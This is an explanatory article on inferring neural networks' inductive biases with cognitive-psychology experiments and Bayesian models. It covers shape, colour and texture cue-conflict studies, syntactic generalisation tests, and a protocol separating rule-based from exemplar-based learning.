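# Using cognitive models to describe the inductive biases of neural networks

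## What an inductive bias is and how behaviour reveals it

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal values, called parameters or weights. Such networks sort photographs, translate documents and write chatbots' replies. Each learns from a finite set of examples, and how it treats cases outside that set depends on its inductive bias, because the examples alone never determine this. Engineers rarely write this bias down because they do not choose it directly. It results from the architecture, the training procedure and the data together. Researchers therefore try to infer it from networks' behaviour, using experiments and models from cognitive psychology, which has always had to study the human mind in the same way.

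Suppose a teacher shows a learner a green diamond and calls it a "dax", shows a purple circle and calls it a "fep", then asks for the name of a green circle. It is a dax if colour decides the name and a fep if shape does, and the two examples fit both answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses this example, with invented words so that the categories are new to both people and networks.

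The teacher's examples fit more than the colour rule and the shape rule. Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects, and the teacher has named only two of them, which leaves four ways to name the rest. The other two possibilities are that everything except a purple circle is a dax, or that everything except a green diamond is a fep. The green circle is a dax under two of the four schemes and a fep under the other two, so if all four were equally likely, no method of guessing could beat a coin toss. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely states the theorem as saying that if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. A learner that beats chance does so because its preferences happen to suit the world it is in.

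An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The idea goes back to Mitchell (1980), who, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defined bias as any basis for that choice "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term is not a criticism, because a learner with no bias could repeat the names it had heard but would have no basis for naming anything else.

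The green circle can also be used to measure the bias, because the four naming schemes disagree about it. All four fit every training example, so accuracy on those examples can't distinguish between them.

Vafa and colleagues show in a less artificial setting how much good training performance can hide. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the planets' positions. It did this well, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A learner already inclined towards Newtonian mechanics should learn this quickly, but the network's predictions were poor. When the researchers fitted a formula to them, the resulting law of gravity looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on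 which part of the data they used.

Their general procedure repeats this kind of test over many small artificial datasets. It checks whether the network gives the same answer to inputs that the proposed theory treats as the same situation, and usually gives different answers to inputs that the theory treats as different. Both checks are necessary because a network that answered "yes" to everything would pass the first. The procedure does not score accuracy, since several extrapolations may be legitimate.

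### A family, a trained network and a prompt

"The network's inductive bias" is an ambiguous phrase, because the learner in question can be any of three things.

An inductive bias can belong to a network family, which Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, define as a set of networks that share their design, including architecture and training procedure, and differ only in random factors such as the starting values of the parameters. A family's bias is a tendency across training runs. If someone trained a hundred such networks on the dax and the fep, perhaps seventy would label the green circle a dax.

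The learner can be a single trained network, which already treats the green circle in a particular way that may or may not be typical of its family. It can also be a pretrained network learning in context. A user puts the dax and the fep into the prompt, and the network answers based on the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In that case, the learner and its bias are both products of earlier training.

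Findings about one of these do not transfer to the others, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports on fifteen image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They reached almost identical accuracy but differed noticeably in how strongly they grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and this preference had no significant correlation with accuracy. It also drifted within a single network during training. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* (Barrett and Ritter, 2017), a plain-language account of the same work, compares a conclusion from one trained network to a conclusion from one human subject. An average across a family of networks is likewise a poor guide to the particular copy that somebody deploys.

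The difference between learning in weights and learning in context can be even larger. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, trained small transformers on artificial stimuli and tested them on a new combination of features. Networks that had learned the labels in training classified it using the fewest features that explained the labels (rule-based generalisation). Similar networks that had to take the labels from the prompt relied on overall similarity to the examples there (exemplar-based generalisation) and split their answers evenly.

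Chan and colleagues also gave a comparable task, in words, to a language model with 70 billion parameters, and its in-context answers were partly rule-based. A model with one billion parameters showed almost none of this tendency. Small transformers also became rule-based in context when they were trained on sequences that required it. So the architecture alone does not determine the in-context bias. The researchers did not test how the language models use information in their weights, because that would have meant controlling the training data and retraining at scale.

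These results come from 2022 models, and the trend with size makes it unwise to assume they hold for current systems. More recent support is modest. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that every way of supplying information in context led to memorisation, but presents this as agreeing with the result of Chan and colleagues rather than as an independent finding.

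### What a cognitive model adds to a list of scores

A cognitive model is a simple, explicit model that predicts a learner's responses from its inputs, using a few interpretable parameters. It goes further than a record of a network's answers to ambiguous tests. Psychologists' models of people typically have fewer than 20 parameters and consist of parts with a plain meaning, such as noise in the senses or a threshold for deciding (Ma and Peters, 2020, *A neural network walks into a lab*).

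The smallest useful example of a cognitive model has one parameter, the probability *w* that a learner goes by colour rather than shape. Suppose many networks from one family see the dax and the fep, and 80 per cent of them then call the green circle a dax. This gives a *w* of 0.8, so the model predicts that 80 per cent will call a purple diamond a fep. A table of scores would have no entry for the purple diamond until the networks were tested on it. If most of them call it a dax instead, they may be following the scheme in which only purple circles are feps, and no value of *w* will fit both results.

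Li and colleagues add that a model of this kind has to reproduce the behaviour of the whole system, from input to output, whereas methods that explain one prediction at a time necessarily give only a partial account of it.

The drawback of this simplicity is that somebody has to decide in advance that colour and shape are the features worth modelling. Ma and Peters concede that such handcrafting introduces assumptions that may be impossible to verify and may not hold in richer tasks. Lake (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, describes the same trade-off in models of human behaviour: Bayesian models (explained below) make it easy to test different inductive biases but hard to avoid over-simplification, while the reverse is true of neural networks.

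### Behaviour and internals

The main alternative is to study the network's weights and internal activity. Researchers usually relate the two approaches using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain with a cash register. The computational level is the problem the machine solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as using decimal digits and carrying. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or silicon. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the same scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Cognitive models belong to the computational and algorithmic levels.

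The physical level of brains is itself a mystery, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people understand very well the hardware and software these models run on, though not the procedure by which a model reaches its decisions. Knowing every weight in a network does not reveal that procedure.

One practical reason to start from behaviour is that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders often have no other evidence. Vafa and colleagues raise a subtler problem with studying internals. Researchers often train a small predictor to read some quantity, such as the state of a game board, off a network's internal activity. But many different quantities can often be read off this way, and the predictor's success does not show which of them the network uses. Testing how the network extrapolates examines this more directly.

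A clear weakness of behavioural tests is that they do not show how a network produces its bias. Two networks could give the same answer on every test item but compute it in different ways. Ritter and colleagues showed that their networks favoured shape, but acknowledged that they had not found out how the parameters produced this preference.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Many cognitive models are Bayesian, meaning they describe a learner as revising probabilities by Bayes' rule. The dax example shows how the rule works.

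Take a learner that considers only two hypotheses, "shape decides the name" and "colour decides the name". Before the lesson it gives shape a probability of 0.8 and colour 0.2. These numbers are its prior. Suppose too that the learner expects the teacher to use the wrong name one time in ten. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. Bayes' rule gets the posterior by multiplying prior by likelihood and dividing by the total over all hypotheses:

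$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Both hypotheses predict "dax" for the green diamond and "fep" for the purple circle, so each has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.648 for shape and 0.162 for colour, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the priors. Ambiguous training sets are useful to researchers because they leave the learner's prior unchanged, so its answer to the next question can reveal that prior.

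Now the teacher shows a purple diamond and calls it a fep, which the colour rule predicts and the shape rule does not.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "fep" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape decides | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Colour decides | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

One informative example has overturned a four-to-one preference.

A researcher runs the calculation backwards to infer the prior from learners' answers. After only the two ambiguous examples, the learner's probability that the teacher will call the green circle a dax is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If such learners answer in proportion to their probabilities, about 26 in 100 will say "dax", and the researcher can recover the prior of 0.2 from that count. But if they always give the more probable name, all 100 will say "fep", and the researcher learns only that the prior for colour was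 below one half. Any measurement of a prior therefore depends on an assumption about how the learner turns probabilities into answers.

Bayesian models of cognition can express an inductive bias as a prior, without requiring that the network itself perform Bayesian calculations. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that is only roughly Bayesian, partly because the system's departures from the model are what need explaining at another level of analysis.

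### How the direction of study turned

For decades, psychologists did the reverse and used neural networks to describe people. These networks, which they called connectionist models, were small, usually with tens to hundreds of artificial neurons. Ma and Peters list examples that include models of how children learn the English past tense and how adults recall a list in order. Bayesian models of cognition also drew on computing. Griffiths, Zhu and Grant (2024) recall in *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* that discoveries in statistical machine learning informed accounts of human thought.

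Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind proposed treating the network as the experimental subject instead. The researcher first proposes a property of the input that the network may be relying on. A person should be able to judge this property intuitively, as with the shape of an object, even if no program can compute it. The researcher then predicts how a network that relied on the property would respond to particular inputs, builds a set of probe examples to cover them, and runs the experiment. Ritter and colleagues called this approach "artificial cognitive psychology", and in 2017 they knew of only two earlier machine learning studies that had used behavioural probes for this purpose. These experiments can only provide evidence for or against properties that somebody has thought to propose.

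Researchers still train networks to predict human behaviour, as in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, but the aim of that work is to understand people.

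## Designing tests in which two biases give different answers

The question about the green circle is an example of what researchers call a cue conflict. A researcher chooses two features that a learner might use, trains the learner on examples in which both features predict every label, and then tests it on items where they predict different labels. Most disagreements about the results come from choices about the stimuli, the number of networks, the baseline and the difficulty of the two features.

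### Choices in building the test

Artificial stimuli give the most control. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, made some of their objects out of 60 binary digits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture, so that no feature was easier to detect than another. Photographs are closer to what deployed networks handle, but nobody controls how well shape and texture each predict the labels in a million photographs. If a network trained on them classifies by texture when the two conflict, it may simply have learned that texture predicted the labels better.

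Testing a claim about one trained network requires many test items but no other networks, while testing a claim about a network family requires many training runs. If 7 out of 10 networks classify items by shape, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the family runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. This includes 50 per cent, so the family may have no preference. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent.

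An untrained copy of the network is a safer baseline than uniform chance (one half with two possible answers, one third with three), because an untrained network can depart from chance when some pairs of objects look more alike in the raw input. Feinman and Lake tested which of three objects an untrained image network would match to a given one. It matched the object with the same shape 38 per cent of the time, the one with the same colour 42 per cent and the one with the same texture 20 per cent. When they printed the texture directly onto the coloured shape, the untrained network already favoured shape, so they moved texture into a separate image channel.

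The last choice is whether to make the two features equally easy to learn. A researcher can compare their difficulty by training separate copies of the network on each feature alone and counting how many examples each copy needs. If a network prefers a feature because it is easier to learn, that preference is part of its inductive bias. A difference in difficulty confounds the test only when the researcher wants to study something else, such as a preference for simple rules, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues measure the bias towards particular features separately.

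### Shape against colour

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) credits Landau and colleagues with first showing that two- and three-year-olds tend to apply a new noun to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or texture. Ritter and colleagues adapted this experiment for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

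Each trial used three photographs: a probe, an object with the same shape but a different colour, and an object with the same colour but a different shape. In one trial, the probe was a silver tuning fork, and the other two objects were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The researchers gave these two objects different names, then gave the probe the name of whichever was closer to it in the network's final layer of features. The shape bias is the proportion of probes given the shape match's name, so 0.5 means no preference.

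The image classifier Inception scored 0.68 on 50 triples from a child-development laboratory and 0.97 on 30 triples that one of the researchers collected from the web. The laboratory photographs had varied backgrounds, while the web photographs had plain white ones. The size of the bias therefore depends on the test set, although its direction was the same on both.

Over fifteen training runs, the laboratory score averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05. That deviation is only two or three answers out of 50 triples, although Ritter and colleagues emphasise how large the variation is. The average was 0.45 at the start of training, and the preference for shape appeared long before the networks had finished learning. Ritter and colleagues also trained a second type of network that took Inception's features as its input. Its shape bias closely matched that of the particular Inception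 network that supplied the features, which suggests that a bias can pass from one component of a system to another.

ImageNet is too large and varied to show which experiences produced this preference. Feinman and Lake instead trained small networks to name objects by shape alone, while colour and texture varied at random. They then showed each network an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and tested which of three other objects it treated as most similar. A network with one hidden layer chose the object with the same shape in 80 per cent of trials after 3 examples of each of 4 categories, compared with 35 per cent before training. A small convolutional network, which slides filters across an image, needed 6 examples of each of 8 categories to reach 75 per cent.

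This experiment shows that a dozen examples can give a network a bias that extends to objects unlike any it has seen. It is not a cue conflict in the strict sense, because the names followed shape alone and so the training was not ambiguous.

### Shape against texture

A year after Ritter and colleagues reported a shape bias in ImageNet networks, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported nearly the opposite (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

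$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1 per cent, and the three other networks scored between 17 and 43 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Texture competes with shape much more strongly than colour does, because ImageNet networks hardly need colour. In a later experiment, ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy on greyscale images. Ritter and colleagues also used a different measure. They compared images by their features inside the network, whereas Geirhos and colleagues recorded the label the network gave. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that the later layers of such networks contain more information about shape than the networks use to classify images. A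 similarity test can therefore detect shape information that has little effect on the label.

The style-transfer images have drawn much criticism. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first criticism. Removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did.

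Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the formula gives the same score to a network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent as to one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent, although the first barely recognises anything. Their own benchmark shows clean shape cues and clean texture cues in separate images and measures how highly the network ranks the right label. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 on the older images to 0.49, or no preference. This measures more fairly how well the network can use each cue, but because the cues are in separate images, it can't show which one the network follows when they disagree.

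Burgert and colleagues also used images without conflicting cues. They damaged one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much of their accuracy networks and people kept. Smoothing away texture left ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its accuracy and people with 98 per cent. Cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left ResNet-50 with only 28 per cent and people with 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts.

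Shuffling an image might destroy more of it than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by using a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate how much each kind of damage reduced the differences between categories, and comparing accuracy at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture. However, the study also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. Four of the five networks already lost more from blurring at the paper's example settings, before any matching, so the change of method may explain much of the reversal.

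The narrow finding that older convolutional networks usually follow texture in style-transfer images has held up. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs, and the answer changes with the method used to remove each feature.

Newer kinds of network rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues find a significant shape preference in OpenCLIP, trained on images paired with text, and in DINOv2, trained on images alone. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models are more shape-based than traditional convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that language guidance during training made image networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

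Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fall between the older networks and people in how often they follow shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the style-transfer images, and most of them followed shape in 53 to 74 per cent of the answers that matched either cue. Changing only the prompt could lower the figure to 49 per cent or raise it to 72, so it is hard to attribute a single bias to such a model.

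In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran the dax and fep test on versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. They put the labelled examples in the prompt, either as photographs of toy objects or as written descriptions. On average the models moderately favoured shape over colour, and in this test all three did so more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. With descriptions, they tended to favour whichever feature was mentioned first. The researchers suggest that the models may treat word order as a hint about what matters, as people sometimes do. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

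### Word order against tree structure

The same design works for grammar. English speakers turn "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?" by moving the auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. A learner who sees only short sentences like this could adopt either of two rules. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The tree-structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the words group into phrases.

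Longer sentences do not always distinguish the two rules. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" under both, because the main auxiliary is also the first one. The rules give different questions when the extra clause is part of the subject, as in "The dog that can swim will bark". The tree-structure rule gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?", and the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

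In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both the rule "move the main clause's auxiliary" and the rule "move the first auxiliary", and the networks were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Training also included statements with an extra clause in the subject, which the networks only had to copy, so they had seen this type of sentence before the test. The networks often garbled the full question, but the first word showed which auxiliary they had moved.

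In a second experiment, a network had to change a past-tense verb to the present tense, in which the verb must agree with its subject. In training, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were always both singular or both plural. In a test sentence such as "The dog near the cats barked", a network that follows tree structure produces "barks", while one that uses the nearest noun produces "bark".

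Architectural details with no obvious connection to grammar changed the results. LSTMs and GRUs, two similar designs that read a sentence one word at a time, generalised differently. The tree-structure rule was favoured consistently in both experiments only by networks that received each sentence's tree structure along with its words and were built to follow it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do requires syntactic structure in the architecture.

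Later experiments with transformers, which have no built-in trees, cast doubt on this. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller and colleagues (2022) took transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on ambiguous examples. These networks followed tree structure, whereas networks trained from scratch on the same examples did not. The architecture therefore does not need to contain trees if the network has seen enough language, though these networks had seen far more than a child does.

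The type of text seems to matter as well as the amount. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of adults' speech to children, and both generalised more in line with the word-order rule.

Transformers can also learn the tree-structure rule without pretraining. Murty and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training small transformers long after their accuracy on familiar sentence types had stopped improving. Many eventually switched to the tree-structure rule, so a researcher who had stopped training when accuracy levelled off would have reported the opposite bias. Networks of medium depth switched more reliably than very shallow or very deep ones.

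The training task also affects which rule a network learns. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that transformers consistently learned the tree-structure rule when trained to predict every word, including those of the original statement, but often did not when trained to predict only the resulting question.

Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of the effect to particular sentences in the training data. Transformers favoured tree structure when the data included sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can swim will bark", even though these never appeared as questions. With intermediate mixtures of data, networks behaved differently from one random seed to the next. The original design therefore had a weakness. The questions fitted both rules equally well, but the statements that the networks had to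 copy pushed them towards one.

### Separating architecture, data and ease of learning

A preference in a cue conflict can come from the architecture, from the training data, or from one feature being easier to extract. To find out which, researchers change one of these while holding the others fixed.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on the originals.

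Hermann and colleagues achieved much of this change with less drastic alterations. Standard training uses random crops as small as 8 per cent of the picture, which often cut off an object's outline but leave plenty of its texture. The researchers used larger crops and varied the colour, blur and noise. The table gives results for ResNet-50, and each row adds to the changes in the row above.

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
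|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell as the shape bias rose, which suggests that texture really is a useful guide to ImageNet's labels.

Hermann and colleagues compared image architectures trained on the same data and found only small differences between them. Under standard training, all of those they tested still classified images by texture most of the time. Architecture mattered more in the grammar experiments, where two word-by-word networks trained on the same data could follow different rules.

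Hermann and colleagues compared how easily networks learn shape and texture by training separate networks to name one or the other in the same images. Their cleanest test used large letters (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture), so that both features came from the same alphabet. Two convolutional networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' own inductive biases.

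That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Only one feature predicted the labels in each training run, so the result shows that the networks can learn shape, but not which feature they would rely on if both predicted the labels equally well. Some features are also easier to learn than others. Feinman and Lake's convolutional network acquired a colour bias from 6 images, while the smallest set they report for a comparable shape bias had 48. Recognising an object's shape requires combining information from many pixels, while a single pixel can reveal its colour.

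A stricter experiment would combine all these manipulations. The researcher would first adjust the stimuli until each feature alone took the same amount of training to learn. The researcher would then train each architecture on several datasets, one in which both features always predicted the label and others in which one feature was wrong in a known share of examples. An architecture's preference for one feature would come from the architecture if it held across the datasets, and mainly from the data if it reversed when the features' reliability changed. If the preference disappeared once the features were equally easy to learn, ease of learning would explain it.

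This design also measures how strong a bias is. Suppose shape always indicates the right label in training. A network that still classifies by colour when colour indicates the wrong label in one training example out of ten has a much stronger colour bias than one that switches to shape when colour is wrong in one out of a hundred.

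## Testing for rules or for similarity to examples

A cue conflict shows which feature a learner prefers, but not how many features it uses. A learner that calls the green circle a fep may have adopted the rule that circles are feps. Or it may have no rule and just treat the green circle as more similar to the purple circle it has seen than to the green diamond. Psychologists have found evidence that people use both strategies. Dasgupta and colleagues added two training conditions to the cue conflict to make a protocol that distinguishes these strategies in any system that learns categories.

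### Three training conditions

One feature, the discriminant, determines an object's label, while another, the distractor, doesn't affect it. For example, colour might be the discriminant, so that green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps, whatever their shape. Each learner trains in only one condition and then has to name a green circle, which appears in none of the training sets and is correctly called a "dax".

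| Condition | Training set | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% green diamonds (dax), 50% purple circles (fep) | Depends on the feature it prefers | Depends on the feature it prefers |
| Zero shot | 50% green diamonds (dax), 50% purple diamonds (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | 50% green diamonds (dax), 25% purple diamonds (fep), 25% purple circles (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

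Neither strategy comes with a built-in preference for colour or shape, so the cue conflict measures that preference and nothing else.

The zero-shot condition is so named because the learner has seen no examples of circles. A rule learner notices that colour explains the labels and says "dax". An exemplar learner also says "dax", but because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and shares nothing with the purple diamond. This condition can't separate the two strategies, but it is a useful baseline for checking whether the learner has picked up the colour difference and whether an unfamiliar shape interferes with its answer.

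Partial exposure does separate them. Four naming schemes fitted the original two examples, and the purple diamond rules out two of these. The survivors are "green things are daxes", which needs one feature, and "only green diamonds are daxes", which needs two. A rule learner takes the simpler scheme and says "dax". An exemplar learner compares the green circle with what it has stored. The circle has one feature in common with the green diamond, one with the purple circle and none with the purple diamond. So the purple diamond, which settled the question for the rule learner, makes no difference here and the exemplar learner stays undecided. (If it added up similarity over every stored example it would lean a little towards "dax", because the training set has twice as many green diamonds as purple circles.)

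Dasgupta and colleagues treat the two strategies as the ends of a continuum, from using few of the available features to using many. All the training sets are the same size and split evenly between the two labels, so the amount of data and the frequency of the labels cannot explain a difference between conditions.

### Two scores

The protocol computes two scores from accuracy on the held-out combination. In the formulas, *A* is the average accuracy of networks from one family after training in the cue-conflict (CC), zero-shot (ZS) or partial-exposure (PE) condition.

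$$\text{FLB} = A_{\text{CC}} - 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{EvR} = A_{\text{ZS}} - A_{\text{PE}}$$

Feature-level bias (FLB) ranges from −0.5, when the network always classifies by the distractor, to 0.5, when it always classifies by the discriminant. Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is the accuracy lost when the training set includes the distractor's new value. A rule learner scores 0. An exemplar learner with no preference between the features scores about 0.5, because its accuracy drops from about 100 per cent to about 50 per cent.

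Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the second score on learners whose strategy they already knew. They replaced the objects with points on a plane. One coordinate represented the discriminant and the other the distractor, and each combination of their values had its own cluster of points. Neither coordinate was easier to learn, so accuracy in the cue conflict was at chance and feature-level bias could not interfere with the score.

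A linear classifier, which separates the labels with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. The line that leaves the widest gap between the two labels separates green from purple regardless of shape, although a different straight line could separate the green diamonds from everything else.

The researchers then gave the classifier an extra input, the product of the two coordinates, which lets it treat a particular combination as special. Its EvR score rose well above zero. They then applied two standard penalties on the size of the classifier's weights. The L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, reduced the score. The L1 penalty, which tends to set unneeded weights to exactly zero, returned it to zero. The score therefore followed the number of features in use, as it should.

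For the exemplar end, they used Gaussian processes, which here predict a point's label from its similarity to the training points. The Gaussian processes had a high EvR, which rose when the researchers shortened the distance over which two points count as similar.

Small neural networks fell in between. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units had a higher EvR than one with 2 units, but arranging the 16 units in four layers made no further difference. Some spare capacity seems to be necessary for exemplar-based behaviour, though it isn't the only cause.

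### Film reviews

Real features are rarely as evenly matched as two coordinates, so Dasgupta and colleagues ran a more realistic test with reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film". That word appears in roughly half the reviews and is no more common in positive ones than in negative ones.

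Suppose the held-out reviews are the positive ones containing "film". In the cue conflict condition, every negative training review contains the word and no positive one does. In the zero-shot condition, no training review contains it. In the partial exposure condition, half of the negative training reviews contain it and none of the positive ones do.

The network was a small LSTM with 20 hidden units. It classified 19.7 per cent of the held-out reviews correctly after cue-conflict training, 84 per cent after zero-shot training and 30.1 per cent after partial exposure. The scores are:

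$$\text{FLB} = 0.197 - 0.5 \approx -0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{EvR} = 0.84 - 0.301 \approx 0.54$$

The first score means that the network found one word much easier to use than the sentiment of a whole review, which is hardly surprising. Dasgupta and colleagues read the second as a sign of exemplar-based reasoning, but an undecided network would have dropped only to about 50 per cent, for an EvR of 0.34. This network dropped well below 50 per cent, following the word "film" about 70 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.20 of the score probably comes from its preference for that word.

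Even the 0.34 isn't clear evidence that networks compare reviews with stored examples. A network might learn to call a review negative if it contains "film" and to judge by sentiment if it doesn't. That procedure fits every training review in partial exposure but gets every held-out one wrong. It counts as exemplar-based under the researchers' definition because it uses more features than necessary, but it need not compare reviews with one another.

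### Separating the scores with a regression

One way to remove the effect of feature preference is to measure many pairs of features and estimate what would happen if the preference were zero. Dasgupta and colleagues did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose six pairs of attributes, such as "male" with "high cheekbones", and trained ResNets of 18 sizes on them. They ran each setup 30 times and kept only networks that reached 75 per cent accuracy on new photographs of the kinds used in training.

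Feature-level bias varied a lot between feature pairs. The networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally easy. EvR varied with this bias, so the raw score partly measures which feature is easier to learn.

The researchers therefore plotted each pair's EvR against its feature-level bias, with both on a logit scale, which stretches out proportions near 0 and 1, and fitted a straight line. The intercept is the height of the line where feature-level bias is zero, so it estimates the EvR of a pair whose features are equally easy to learn. It was positive, meaning that the networks lost accuracy under partial exposure even after their preferences were accounted for. This suggests they are exemplar-based to some degree. Neither the width nor the depth of the network made a difference.

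The line is based on only six pairs of attributes, five of which include "male", so the evidence is narrower than the number of training runs suggests. More runs make each point more precise, but they don't show that the line would be the same for other attributes.

### Why correlation is not enough

EvR might be just another measure of networks' tendency to pick up "spurious" correlations, which machine learning researchers already knew about, and this simpler explanation needs to be ruled out. Shape and colour are correlated in the partial-exposure training set, because every circle is purple, but not in the zero-shot set, because every object is a diamond.

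The size of the correlation depends on two proportions. Let π₀ be the share of purple objects that are circles and π₁ the share of green objects that are circles. If half the objects are green, β is the share of circles in the whole training set, and the correlation is:

$$\rho = \frac{(\pi_0 - \pi_1)/2}{\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi_0 + \pi_1}{2}$$

In partial exposure, half the purple objects are circles and none of the green ones are. So β is 0.25, and the correlation is 0.25 ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.58.

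For comparison, Dasgupta and colleagues made a training set of faces with π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25. Here β is 0.5375, and the correlation is 0.2875 ÷ √(0.5375 × 0.4625), which is also 0.58. The two training sets produced different results, so correlation alone does not determine how networks generalise. With the second set, accuracy stayed close to the zero-shot level and the intercept of the fitted line was about zero.

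A single correlation summarises the shares of four combinations in one number, so it does not show which are missing. In the coloured-shapes example, one in eight objects in the comparison set is a green circle labelled "dax". A learner that has stored some green circles should not be undecided about the next one.

The experiment shows that correlation alone can't predict generalisation. It is much weaker evidence that EvR measures a strategy, because the comparison networks had already been trained on green circles, the items used in the test. The protocol allowed no fairer comparison. With balanced labels and no green circles, the correlation depends only on π₀, and only π₀ = 0.5 gives 0.58. Any other training set with that correlation must include some green circles.

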